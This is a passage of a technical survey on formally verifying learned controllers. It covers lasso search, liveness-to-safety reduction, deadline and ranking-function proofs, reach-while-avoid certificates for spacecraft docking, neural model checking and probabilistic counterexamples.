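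To find such a function, Wooding and colleagues train a small network on sample states, then use a solver to look for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver finds one, they add it and some nearby points to the samples and train again. They found certificates for three two-variable systems, with k = 2 or 3. None of these certificates meets the ordinary conditions (k = 1), which shows that more functions meet the relaxed conditions. However, a different function might still meet the ordinary conditions for the same systems.

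The method uses one recorded run in place of the system's equations. It assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of functions from a known list, or dictionary, and works out the unknown weights from the run. For one system with six functions in its dictionary, a run of seven states was enough. The solver then checks the certificate against the reconstructed equations. These match the real system exactly, and the guarantee carries over to it, if the dictionary contains every function in the true equations, the measurements are free of noise, and the recorded states are varied enough to determine all the weights.

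Suppose we record the run 9, 5, 3, 2 in the braking example and use a dictionary that contains only x and the constant 1. The formula x′ = ½x + ½ fits these data exactly. But for a vehicle 0.6 metres from the wall, it predicts a move back to 0.8 metres, whereas the real vehicle stays where it is. The dictionary lacks the function ReLU(x − 1), and we cannot tell this from the data. If we add that function, the data no longer determine the weights, because ReLU(x − 1) equals x − 1 at every recorded distance. We can detect this second problem because the equations for the weights have more than one solution. To fix it, we would need a run that begins closer than 1 metre to the wall as well as one that begins further away.

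## Why can bounded checking miss a liveness violation?

To find a liveness violation, a bounded checker searches for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. If a system has finitely many states and violates a liveness property of the usual kind, a lasso always exists, and a deep enough search finds it. But if the states are real numbers, a run can miss its goal forever without repeating a state, and a search for a lasso will not find that violation.

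### Why finite systems always have a lasso

Suppose a system has N states and violates ◇G, the requirement that a good state eventually occurs. Then some infinite run contains no good state. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the run's first N + 1 states must be the same, so xᵢ = xⱼ for some i < j ≤ N + 1. The system can follow the run to xᵢ and then repeat the stretch from xᵢ to xⱼ forever. This path, called a lasso, visits only states from the original run, so none of them is good. A search N steps deep is therefore enough to decide ◇G.

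The argument extends to all omega-regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton can check. When the system is finite, these include every formula built from □, ◇ and U. Each such property has an automaton that can visit certain marked states infinitely often exactly when the run violates the property. The automaton and the system, run side by side, have finitely many combined states. A violating run visits marked combined states infinitely often, so at least one of them must recur. The part of the run between two of its occurrences is the loop.

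The property determines what kind of loop a violation needs. For example, if good states should occur infinitely often, the loop must contain no good states, though the path leading to it may contain some.

### Turning liveness into safety

In *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) showed how to find lassos with a tool that can only check safety. They add to the system a slot that can hold a copy of a state and a flag that records whether a good state has occurred. The slot starts empty, and the system may copy its current state into it once, at any step. A combined state is bad if the current state equals the saved one and the flag is still unset.

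Their example is a counter that goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to 0. The requirement is that it eventually reach −1, which it never does. If the system saves the initial state, the run looks like this:

| Step | Counter | Saved state | Good state seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Empty | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

At step 4 the counter equals the saved state and no good state has occurred, so a safety checker reports a violation. Which state will recur isn't known in advance, so the system chooses nondeterministically when to save. The checker checks every possible choice, and if a lasso exists, one of them saves the state where its loop begins.

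Storing a copy of the state roughly doubles the number of state variables. A system with n bits of memory needs n more for the copy, one to show whether a copy has been saved and one for the flag, so 100 bits become 202. The number of states can grow from N to 2N(N + 1). The diameter, which limits how deep a search has to go, grows much less, from d to at most 4d + 3.

In return, methods for proving safety, such as k-induction, can also prove liveness for finite systems. But Giacobbe and colleagues write that IC3, a leading family of algorithms for proving hardware safe at any depth, still falls short on liveness.

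### Fairness

Some liveness properties fail only because the model allows the environment to behave unrealistically. A fairness assumption excludes such behaviour by requiring that certain events happen infinitely often.

Biere and colleagues give the example of two tasks that each count from 0 to 7 and then stay at 7. Only one task can take a turn at each step, and both must eventually reach 7. Without further assumptions, this requirement fails because the first task could get every turn. It would then reach 7 while the other stays at 0, and this state can repeat forever.

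Now assume that each task gets infinitely many turns. A violating loop must then include at least one turn for each task. A turn raises any count below 7, and counts never fall, so such a loop can return to its starting state only if both counts are already 7. That state is good, so there is no violation.

The reduction can include fairness by adding a bit for each fairness assumption. The bit is set if the required event happens after the system has saved a state, and a loop counts as a violation only if all these bits are set. The proof depends on these assumptions, so it does not apply to a real scheduler that can ignore a task for ever.

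Biere and colleagues tested the reduction on a protocol that FireWire devices use to elect a leader. When two devices compete, each chooses a short or a long wait, and a fairness assumption guarantees that they eventually choose differently. On the correct protocol, the translated check took 3.5 to 6 times as long as a conventional liveness check (1,376 seconds versus 357 for four devices). On a faulty version, it took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long but always produced a shortest counterexample.

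### Violations that never repeat a state

The pigeonhole argument fails for real-valued states, because a run can always move to a new one. Consider the braking example without drift, but change the goal from x ≤ 1.1 to x ≤ 1. A vehicle that starts at 9 metres is 1 + 8/2ⁿ metres from the wall after n steps. This is always more than 1, so the vehicle never reaches its goal, and neither does a vehicle that starts anywhere else above 1 metre. But the distance falls at every step, so no state repeats. The lasso query is therefore UNSAT at every depth, although the property is false. (On a real computer, rounding would eventually end the sequence, but the formula describes exact real numbers.)

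With the original goal, x ≤ 1.1, the property is true and the lasso query is also UNSAT at every depth, so the query's result does not distinguish the two cases.

The reduction to safety has the same limitation. Until the vehicle reaches its goal, its current distance is less than any saved distance. This invariant proves that the translated system is safe, which shows only that there is no loop. The absence of a loop would prove that the vehicle arrives if the system were finite.

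Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool, whiRL, can miss liveness violations that are infinite runs with no loop. They write that such violations "are infeasible to detect using bounded model checking" and leave the problem to future work.

Checking longer deadlines does not solve the problem either. With the goal x ≤ 1, the vehicle that starts at 9 metres misses every deadline, so the bounded-response query is SAT at every depth. But the query can also be SAT at every depth when every run reaches its goal. Suppose a system doubles x at each step, starts anywhere with 0 < x ≤ 1 and should reach x ≥ 1. Every run succeeds, but for any deadline, a run that starts close enough to 0 misses it.

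An invariant can prove that the braking vehicle never arrives. If the distance x is above 1, the next distance is ½x + ½, which is also above 1. A vehicle that starts at 9 metres therefore stays where x > 1, and no goal state lies in that region.

When the environment has a choice, it is enough for each state in the set to have one permitted step that stays in the set to refute the property. For example, a drift of up to 0.1 metres may be 0 at every step, in which case the vehicle again never arrives. The states of a lasso form a finite set of this kind.

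Researchers have extended the reduction to some infinite systems. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces* (Schuppan, 2006) covers timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks, and push-down systems, which have an unlimited stack. *Infinite-State Liveness-to-Safety via Implicit Abstraction and Well-Founded Relations* (Daniel, Cimatti and colleagues, 2016) groups states into classes and looks for loops among the classes.

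Such a loop may not correspond to a real violation. In the braking example with the goal x ≤ 1.1, a step from 3 to 2 metres stays in the class x > 1.1, so the class has a loop even though every vehicle eventually leaves it. Daniel and colleagues therefore also use ranking functions to show that a run cannot follow such a loop forever.

### Why Aurora has lassos and Pensieve does not

Aurora, the Internet traffic controller, has 30 real-valued inputs, yet whiRL found a lasso for it. This is possible because Aurora's state is a window of its ten most recent observations, and the model allows observations to repeat. If all ten observations are equal and the next one is the same, the window does not change. If Aurora makes the wrong decision for such a window, it can repeat that decision for ever.

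In the model, the observations can stay the same when Aurora changes its sending rate. This could produce loops that are impossible on a real network, but the loop that whiRL found is plausible. Aurora kept lowering its rate on an excellent connection, and a connection that handles the current traffic without delays or losses should also handle less traffic.

A lasso search can still miss violations in Aurora. Delays could vary slightly at every step without ever repeating, while Aurora makes the wrong decision each time. Finding no loop of up to ten states, or even of any length, would not rule out such a violation.

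Pensieve, the video streamer, cannot have a lasso because its count of remaining chunks falls at every step, so no state repeats. If neither the controller, the environment, nor the requirement depends on such a counter, one can leave it out of the state and search for a lasso among the remaining variables. This is not possible for Pensieve because its network takes the counter as an input.

### Which method can settle which formula

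Hosseini and colleagues compare three methods on four kinds of formula. Besides □, ◇ and U, they use "release", written ψ R φ, which means that φ must hold up to and including the first moment when ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does. In the table, "yes" means that the method can settle some but not all formulas of that kind.

| Method | Aim | ψ R φ | □φ | ψ U φ | ◇φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths | Prove | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
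| Bounded paths | Refute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lassos | Prove | No | No | No | No |
| Lassos | Refute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invariants | Prove | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invariants | Refute | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Checking every path up to a fixed length can prove ◇φ (φ eventually holds) if all of them reach φ within that length, as the braking vehicle reaches 1.1 metres within seven steps. A finite path that hasn't reached φ cannot refute ◇φ, because it might still reach φ later. A lasso, which is a finite path ending in a loop that repeats forever, can refute a formula, but it describes only one run and so cannot prove that all runs satisfy the formula.

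We can refute ◇φ by using an invariant to prove □¬φ, which says that no run ever reaches φ. This can expose violations that have no lasso, but it requires a stronger result than necessary, since a single run that never reaches φ is enough to refute ◇φ. In the braking example with the goal x ≤ 1, the proof succeeds if we consider only the start at 9 metres, but fails if the starting distances include 1 metre, because a vehicle starting there is already at its goal.

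### A loop test that can raise false alarms

The lasso algorithm in Hosseini and colleagues' paper can raise a false alarm because it compares sets of states instead of following a single run. It reports that ◇φ is false if Pₜ, the set of states the system can be in after t steps without having reached the goal, overlaps an earlier set.

In the braking example with the goal x ≤ 1.1, P₀ contains the distances above 1.1 and up to 9 metres. One step takes these to distances above 1.05 and up to 5 metres. Removing the goal states leaves P₁, the distances above 1.1 and up to 5 metres. P₁ overlaps P₀, so the algorithm reports a violation after one step, although every vehicle reaches the goal within seven steps.

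The argument for the algorithm's correctness is mistaken because a state x can be in both sets even if no single run visits it at both times. One run may visit x at the earlier time and a different run at the later time. The test is reliable if the system has only one run, which requires a single initial state and a deterministic environment.

Hosseini and colleagues warn against using bound propagation here, because approximate sets may overlap when the exact sets do not. But the braking example shows that exact sets can also give a false alarm. The front page of their program, *Vern*, mentions no correction, although the program may test for loops differently.

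Their method for refuting ψ R φ with lassos has a similar fault. It looks for a run on which ψ never holds, and then checks separately whether φ can fail. Suppose a system has two runs. On the first, φ always holds and ψ never does. On the second, both hold at the start and φ fails later. Both runs satisfy ψ R φ, but the method combines the absence of ψ on the first run with the failure of φ on the second and reports a violation. A bounded search avoids this by looking for one run on which φ fails before ψ has held.

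### Swinging up a pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues tested their liveness methods on controllers that should swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. At each step, the controller observes the position of the pendulum's free end and applies a torque. The requirement is ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end and 1 is its height when upright. A smaller ε makes the goal stricter.

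Combining the lasso algorithm with bounded paths can prove that the pendulum reaches its goal. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases, so all of them needed an exact solver. The table gives the time in seconds, with the number of steps in brackets. The maximum was 20 steps and 10,000 seconds.

| Recurrent controller | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 neurons | 60 (15) | 32 (13) | 86 (19) | 183 (20) |
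| One layer of 20 neurons | 2,156 (19) | 6,903 (20) | 5,314 (20) | 6,012 (20) |
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 8,626 (18) | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

Five of the twelve searches ended before the maximum depth. They must have reached a verdict, because the lasso algorithm returns "unknown" only after trying every permitted depth. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the controller with one layer of ten neurons performed worst.

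The search depths for that controller are hard to explain. A pendulum that never reaches a height of 0.90 never reaches 0.95 either, so a violation found at step 13 for ε = 0.10 should also appear by step 13 for ε = 0.05, but the search for ε = 0.05 ended at step 19. If the results are instead proofs that the pendulum reaches the given height, the search for 0.85 should go no deeper than the search for 0.90, but it went two steps deeper. Perhaps the table does not always give the smallest sufficient depth.

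The faulty loop test also casts doubt on any violations that the lasso algorithm reported here, because an uncertain starting position allows many different runs. False alarms are less likely than in the braking example, since the pendulum's position and speed and the controller's memory must all match. Confirming a violation would require a single run that returns to exactly the same state, including the controller's memory.

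An "unknown" result is not evidence that the pendulum reaches its goal. A controller might bring it closer and closer to rest at some lower position without ever repeating a state, so a lasso search would miss the violation at any depth.

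## How can it be proved that a controller will eventually reach its goal?

One way to prove that a controller will reach its goal is to have a solver show that no run can miss the goal for k states in a row. This proves a deadline, but it needs a copy of the network for nearly every step. Another way is to find a ranking function, a measure of the remaining distance that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step and cannot fall forever. A solver can check a ranking function with a single step, but somebody has to find the function first.

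### Proving a deadline

The deadline query looks for k consecutive states that all miss the goal:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

Without the initial condition I, the bounded-response query allows the sequence to start in any state. If the answer is UNSAT, any k consecutive states include a good one. Every run then reaches its goal within k − 1 steps, and after each good state another follows within k steps. Good states therefore occur infinitely often, which is more than ◇G requires. If the query keeps I, UNSAT proves only that the first good state occurs within k − 1 steps, which is enough for a vehicle that has to arrive only once.

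In the braking example without drift, with the goal x ≤ 1.1, the answers match those of the bounded-response query. The result is SAT for k = 7, because a vehicle that starts at 9 metres is outside the goal at seven steps, and UNSAT for k = 8.

This result depends on limiting the model to distances of at most 9 metres. If the model allowed 17 metres, the run 17, 9, 5 and so on would contain eight misses, and with no limit the query would be SAT for every k. Here an invariant justifies the limit, because the vehicle starts within 9 metres and never moves away from the wall.

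### When a deadline must exist

Some systems always reach their goal, but no single deadline holds for all their runs. Suppose the environment picks any whole number n at the first step, and the system then counts down from n by one at each step. Every run reaches 0, but for any deadline k, the environment can pick a larger n, so the deadline query is always SAT.

The problem comes from the unlimited choice at the first step. If every run reaches the goal, there are finitely many initial states, and each state has finitely many successors, then there must be a deadline by which all runs reach the goal. Suppose there were no such deadline. Then at least one of the finitely many initial states would have runs that avoid the goal for arbitrarily many steps. That state has finitely many successors, so at least one of them must also have such runs. Repeating the argument from that successor onward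 gives an infinite run that never reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption that every run does.

A learned controller usually starts from a range of real values, so it has infinitely many initial states. A similar argument still works under these conditions:

- the possible states and the initial states each form a bounded set that includes its own boundary;
- the permitted steps are closed, meaning that if a series of permitted steps gets ever closer to some step, that step is permitted too;
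- the goal is open, meaning that it excludes its own boundary.

Suppose again that for every k some run stays outside the goal for k states. Since the states are bounded, we can select an infinite sequence of these runs whose first states approach a limit. From that sequence we can select another whose second states also approach a limit, and so on. The limits form an infinite sequence of states. Each step between them is permitted because the set of permitted steps is closed, and each limit lies outside the goal because the goal is open, so the states outside it form a closed set. The limits are therefore a run that never reaches the goal, which is again a contradiction.

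A deadline exists for the braking goal x ≤ 1.1 even though the goal includes its boundary. Every vehicle also gets below 1.1 metres, and the goal x < 1.1 is open, so it has a deadline. The same deadline works for x ≤ 1.1, because any vehicle that reaches x < 1.1 has also reached x ≤ 1.1.

In general, though, each condition is needed. The earlier system, which doubles x from any start with 0 < x ≤ 1, has no deadline for reaching 1 because the set of starts excludes its boundary point 0. If we add 0 as a start, the property becomes false, since doubling 0 gives 0. If we also count 0 as a goal state and cap x at 1, every run once again reaches the goal, but there is still no deadline because the goal is not open.

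Most controllers discussed here can meet these conditions. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, and disturbances usually come from a range that includes its end points. A controller that takes the action with the highest network score can switch abruptly when two scores tie, but the steps remain closed if the model allows either action at a tie.

### Conflicting verdicts on Aurora

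Amir and colleagues added the deadline query to whiRL 2.0 and used it to prove two liveness properties of Aurora, the Internet traffic controller. Both proofs hold for connections of any duration.

One of the two properties is that Aurora always eventually raises its sending rate while conditions stay excellent. But Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate, as a counterexample to a property with the same description. The two results would contradict each other if they used the same network, definition of excellent conditions and permitted steps. Repeating the loop produces any number of misses in a row, so the deadline query would be SAT for every k.

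The two teams may have checked different networks. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora to use ReLU, and training the same design twice can produce different weights. Neither team says whether the weights are identical. Confusion with the weaker property, that Aurora eventually changes its rate, seems unlikely because Amir and colleagues list the two properties separately in their talk slides.

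The public release, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), contains the code and the original experiments, but its description omits the source of the weights. Running both queries on both networks would show whether the conflict comes from the weights. Until then, neither verdict should be treated as true of Aurora in general.

### Docking a spacecraft

It is harder to prove that a controller will reach its goal when it needs many steps to get there. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) studied a spacecraft whose goal is to dock with another. Its state is its position (x, y) relative to the target and its velocity in each direction. It counts as docked when it is inside a square with 0.7-metre sides, centred on the target.

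They began with an existing controller that had two layers of 256 neurons. Queries about it took a long time, and in many regions the solver found a counterexample for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts about 0.7 metres from the target, moves steadily away and turns round only after many steps.

Mandal and colleagues therefore trained a new controller that would be easier to verify. It has two layers of 20 neurons and uses ReLU instead of tanh. Training runs start within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. The reward depends on the Manhattan distance |x| + |y|, which is piecewise linear, unlike the straight-line distance. They also removed two inputs, the overall speed and the speed limit, to make irregular paths less likely.

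The Manhattan distance does not fall at every step, because the spacecraft sometimes moves away from its goal. The paper therefore checks a weaker property, that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed ε. Speed here is the sum of the sizes of the two velocities. The paper argues from this property that the spacecraft must at some point move closer. If it never did, its speed would fall by more than ε every k steps and eventually become negative, which is impossible.

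The check covered positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. Mandal and colleagues split this space into 71 regions, and the solver returned UNSAT for every one, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, while the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions close to the target were the hardest to check.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the spacecraft docks. They say the proof also needs a second property: whenever a step brings the spacecraft closer, it must be closer by more than ε within some number of steps. They leave this to future work.

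Even the two properties together would not be enough. Imagine a spacecraft that repeats this cycle forever:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At every step either the distance or the speed falls by 1, and every approach brings the spacecraft closer by 1. Both properties therefore hold for any ε below 1, but the spacecraft never gets closer than a distance of 1. A proof that the spacecraft arrives would also have to show a limit on how far it can move away between approaches.

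The argument also works only while the spacecraft stays within the positions and speeds that the solver checked. A spacecraft at rest exactly on the target cannot get any closer or slower, so the checked regions must exclude at least that state. Mandal and colleagues do not explain how they excluded it.

They also describe several attempts that failed:

- **Polar coordinates.** These describe the position by an angle and the straight-line distance, which makes the property simpler. They trained a controller that worked in simulation, but the equations of motion became too complicated to verify.
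- **Sets of states.** Working forward, they could not find a series of sets that ended inside the goal. Working backward from the goal, they had difficulty computing large enough sets.
- **A grid.** They divided the states into cells and looked for paths between cells. However finely they divided the grid, it contained loops, and every cell had a path that led out of the region. At least some of these paths were spurious. On one, the spacecraft heads for the target, then moves into a cell where its velocity points the other way.

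### Measures that must keep falling

A ranking function avoids the need to check long sequences of steps. For the braking example without drift, let V(x) = x − 1, the distance to the 1-metre mark. The controller halves V at each step. Until the vehicle reaches the goal x ≤ 1.1, V is above 0.1, so it falls by more than 0.05 per step. V starts at no more than 8 and never becomes negative, so the vehicle must reach its goal within 8/0.05 = 160 steps.

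The solver can use one copy of the network to confirm that V falls. It searches for a distance x between 1.1 and 9 metres from which V falls by less than 0.05. The neuron is always active at these distances, so this requires ½·(x − 1) < 0.05, which means x < 1.1. No distance in the range satisfies this, so the answer is UNSAT.

The bound of 160 steps is far above the true figure of seven. The function log₂(10·(x − 1)) would give the exact figure, because it is about 6.3 at 9 metres, falls by exactly 1 at each step and is at most 0 at the goal. But most network verifiers cannot handle logarithms, and even a loose bound proves that the controller will reach the goal.

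Ranking functions have a clear advantage when progress is slow. Suppose the controller moved the vehicle only a thousandth of the remaining distance to the mark at each step. From 9 metres, the vehicle would need 4,380 steps to reach its goal, so a deadline proof would need thousands of copies of the network. A ranking proof would still need only one copy, because V would fall by at least 0.0001 per step until the vehicle arrived.

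V must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step, and it must have a lower limit. Without a fixed minimum fall, V could take the values 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on, never reaching 0, and the vehicle would never reach the goal x ≤ 1. The lower limit rules out functions such as −x for a vehicle that reverses 1 metre at each step. This function falls by 1 every time, but the vehicle only gets further from the wall.

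Ranks can be any ordered values, as long as no sequence of ranks can fall forever. This allows a proof for the environment that picks any whole number and counts down, even though it has no deadline. We give the initial state the rank (1, 0) and each later state the rank (0, n), where n is the current count. We compare ranks by their first entries, and by their second entries if the first are equal. The first step lowers the rank whatever number the environment picks, and each later step lowers n by 1.

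Lyapunov functions, which A. M. Lyapunov introduced in 1892, are closely related. Such a function is 0 at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves, like a store of energy draining away. Control engineers use it to prove that a system settles towards its resting point, though the system may never reach it. In the braking example, V is a Lyapunov function for distances of 1 metre or more, and the vehicle approaches the mark without ever getting there. It does enter every region that extends beyond the mark, such as x ≤ 1.1. In a random environment, a related certificate only has to fall on average.

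### Certificates of safe arrival

The docking spacecraft must also obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches the target. In the companion study on Lyapunov barrier certificates, Mandal and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations of each of seven network designs. Safety was harder to learn than docking. For example, a network with two layers of 16 neurons docked in every run but was safe in only 30% of them. Docking took at least 50 steps on average for every design, so proving that the spacecraft docks by a deadline would require dozens of copies of the network.

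They instead used a single function V to prove both requirements. A reach-while-avoid certificate has two thresholds, α and β, with α greater than β, and must meet these conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β in every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state;
- from any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

V must also have a lower bound. A run starts with V at or below β, and V keeps falling until the run reaches the goal. V therefore never rises to α on the way, so the run meets no unsafe state before the goal. Because V is bounded below, it cannot fall forever, so the run must eventually reach the goal.

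The guarantee ends at the goal, because the third condition does not apply to steps from goal states. In the braking example with a drift of up to 0.1 metres and the goal 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.1, V(x) can be x at safe distances and 10 at unsafe ones, with β = 9, α = 10 and ε = 0.05. Each step from a distance above 1.1 metres brings the vehicle at least 0.05 metres closer and leaves it at least 0.95 metres away. All the conditions hold, so the vehicle reaches the goal safely. But it can then drift from 1 metre to 0.4 metres in six steps, as an earlier section showed.

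Mandal and colleagues define the task more strictly, requiring that the system never enter an unsafe state, even after it reaches the goal. The difference does not matter if the manoeuvre ends when the spacecraft docks. If the vehicle keeps operating after it arrives, the proof also needs an invariant that covers that period.

### Training a controller with its certificate

Mandal and colleagues represent V with a second network, which has two layers of 30 neurons, and train it together with the controller, which has two layers of 20. As with the barrier certificates described earlier, a solver (here Marabou) checks the conditions, and any violation it finds leads to new samples and another round of training.

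Because the controller changes along with the certificate, this method produces a new verified controller. It does not verify one that already exists.

Mandal and colleagues tested starting squares that extend from 1 to 5 metres from the target in each direction, with five attempts per square and a 12-hour limit. Ordinary certificates succeeded only once, for the smallest square. They then fixed the value of V in advance for all goal and unsafe states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the network no longer has to learn low values for the goal. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for the 2-metre square, in just under two hours on average. Two of five succeeded for the 3-metre square, and none for the larger ones.

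Dividing the journey into stages extended the proof to a larger starting area. The first controller takes the spacecraft to the target from a small square. Each later controller starts from a larger square and only has to reach the region covered by the previous stage's certificate. A simple rule chooses which controller to use. Five stages covered a square extending 11 metres in each direction. The work took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage, or 7.7 hours with an average attempt at the last stage.

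The certificates guarantee arrival but bound the arrival time only loosely. In these experiments ε was 10⁻⁷, so if V starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, for example, the conditions guarantee arrival only within ten million steps, although simulated spacecraft usually docked in far fewer.

### Certificates for any temporal formula

Training a certificate and then checking it also works for requirements other than reach-while-avoid. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to formulas of linear temporal logic. It verifies digital circuits, and the only neural network involved is the certificate.

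The method runs the circuit alongside the kind of automaton described in the previous section, which can visit its marked states infinitely often exactly when a run violates the requirement. The network assigns a rank to each combined state of the circuit and automaton. The rank must never rise and must fall at every step from a marked state. Since the rank cannot fall forever, no run can visit marked states infinitely often, so no run violates the requirement.

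One of their examples is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 items and empties again. It should be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. It violates this property if, after some moment, it is never full again. The automaton guesses that moment, then stays in a marked state for as long as the buffer is not full. If c is the number of items, the rank there is 8 − c while the buffer is filling and 8 + c while it is emptying. The rank falls by 1 at every step, so the buffer must become full and the guess must be wrong.

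The 2024 conditions apply to every combined state, including those that no run can reach. This makes some true requirements impossible to prove. In the hardware counter discussed earlier, where a must hold until b does, the automaton can stay in a marked state forever, but only from combined states that never occur. No rank could keep falling round such a loop. The 2025 method of Giacobbe and colleagues therefore adds an invariant I, which gives four conditions:

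1. Every initial state is in I.
2. No step leads from I to a state outside it.
3. No step from a state in I raises the rank.
4. Every step from a marked state in I lowers the rank.

The first two conditions make I an inductive invariant, and the last two make the rank a ranking function within I. A single network represents both I and the rank, because I is the set of states whose rank is at or below a learned threshold.

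The braking example without drift fits this scheme. For the requirement ◇(x ≤ 1.1), the automaton stays in a marked state while x is above 1.1. The set I can be the distances from 1 to 9 metres, and the rank can be (x − 1)/0.05, rounded down to a whole number. The rank is 160 at 9 metres and falls by at least 1 at every step until the vehicle arrives.

The 2024 version trains its network by gradually adjusting the weights, using transitions from random runs. The 2025 version starts with no samples and adds only the counterexamples that the checker finds. After each round, a mixed-integer solver looks for weights that satisfy the conditions on all the samples. If no such weights exist, the method tries a larger network. In both versions, the final check covers a single step of the circuit, however long its runs are.

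The 2024 method was tested on 194 tasks. For any time limit below five hours, it completed on average 11% more of them than the leading commercial tool, and 34% and 60% more than the academic tools nuXmv and ABC. The 2025 comparison used 634 tasks, and the results depended on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Result for the 2025 method |
|---|---|
| Liveness only | Faster than the best rival on 66% of tasks, and 1,000 times faster on 11% |
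| Safety and liveness combined | Faster than the leading tools on 61% of tasks, and 10,000 times faster on 27% |
| Safety only | No faster than the best existing tools; every approach finished 80% of tasks in under a second |

These speeds do not carry over directly to learned controllers. A circuit has finitely many states, so its rank takes finitely many values and any strict decrease is enough. For a controller with real-valued states, the proof must also establish a fixed minimum decrease and a lower bound on the rank. The query for each step would have to include the controller's network and a model of the physical environment, as well as the certificate's network.

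## Why do probabilistic requirements need different methods?

A probabilistic requirement limits how likely a violation may be, so one violating run does not refute it. An ordinary bounded model checker only has to find such a run, but for a probabilistic requirement the checker must also calculate the total probability of all violating runs, and there are often too many to list. Some methods prove a bound on this probability without listing the runs, either by grouping states or by using a function whose expected value falls as the system runs. Simulation gives an estimate with a margin of error.

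### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain is a transition system in which every step has a probability. P(s, s′) is the probability of going from state s to state s′, and the probabilities of all the steps out of a state add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. The probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

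In a Markov decision process, the probabilities also depend on which action is chosen in each state. The learner makes these choices during training, and the fixed controller makes them afterwards, so the controller and environment then form a Markov chain. Some choices may remain open, for example if the drift can take any value between 0 and D and nobody knows how likely each value is. The requirement must then hold however the drift varies within that range, so a checker computes the highest possible probability of failure.

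*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) uses a logic with formulas such as P≥p(◇≤k G), which means the system reaches a good state within k steps with probability at least p.

Suppose the braking vehicle has no drift, but obeys each command only with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. From 9 metres it has to obey seven commands to reach its goal, x ≤ 1.1. The probability that it obeys the first seven is 0.9⁷ = 0.478. A later deadline leaves room for some failures:

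| Deadline (steps) | Probability of arriving in time |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 0.813 |
| 9 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.987 |

There is no need to list runs to get these numbers. Let pₖ(n) be the probability that the vehicle obeys n more commands within k steps. Then

pₖ(n) = 0.9·pₖ₋₁(n − 1) + 0.1·pₖ₋₁(n),

where pₖ(0) = 1, and p₀(n) = 0 if n is above 0. The ten-step answer requires at most 70 of these values, although there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of obeyed and disobeyed commands. Without a deadline, the same reasoning gives one linear equation per state. Han and colleagues note that tools such as PRISM can check models with millions of states fairly quickly.

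### A counterexample is a set of runs

The vehicle arrives within ten steps with probability 0.987, which violates the requirement that this probability be at least 0.99. No single run is enough to show the violation. For example, the vehicle could fail to arrive because it ignores all ten commands, but the probability of that run is one in ten billion, and the requirement allows failures with a total probability of up to 0.01.

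To refute the requirement, we must show that the runs that miss the deadline have a total probability above 0.01. The most likely of these runs contain exactly four disobeyed commands, and each has probability 0.9⁶·0.1⁴, or about 0.000053. It takes 189 such runs to exceed 0.01. Han and colleagues define a counterexample as a set of violating runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

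To find the smallest set of violating runs whose total probability exceeds the limit, the algorithm treats the Markov chain as a weighted graph. A step with probability q gets length −log q, so multiplying probabilities becomes adding lengths, and the most probable violating run is the shortest path to a bad state. The algorithm then finds the second shortest path, the third, and so on, until the total probability of the paths found exceeds the limit.

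Finding the first failing run is quick, but a counterexample can require an enormous number of them. Suppose a system fails with probability ε in each round and otherwise tries again. According to *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), refuting the claim that it fails with probability at most 1 − δ takes at least log δ / log(1 − ε) runs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 688 runs. For a protocol in which four processes elect a leader, Han and colleagues saw the number of runs grow into the millions as the probability limit approached 1.

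Sometimes no finite set of runs is enough to show that a probabilistic requirement is false. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a state that leads either to a bad state or back to itself, each with probability ½. The system reaches the bad state with probability 1, so the requirement that it reach the bad state with probability less than 1 is false. But the runs that get there have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and any finite number of them add up to less than 1. This happens only with strict limits. A false requirement of the form "at most p" always has a finite counterexample.

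A list of 688 runs is not much help to an engineer. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a tool that instead looks for a small part of the model's description sufficient to violate the limit. If the model still contains choices, the counterexample must also specify how to make them.

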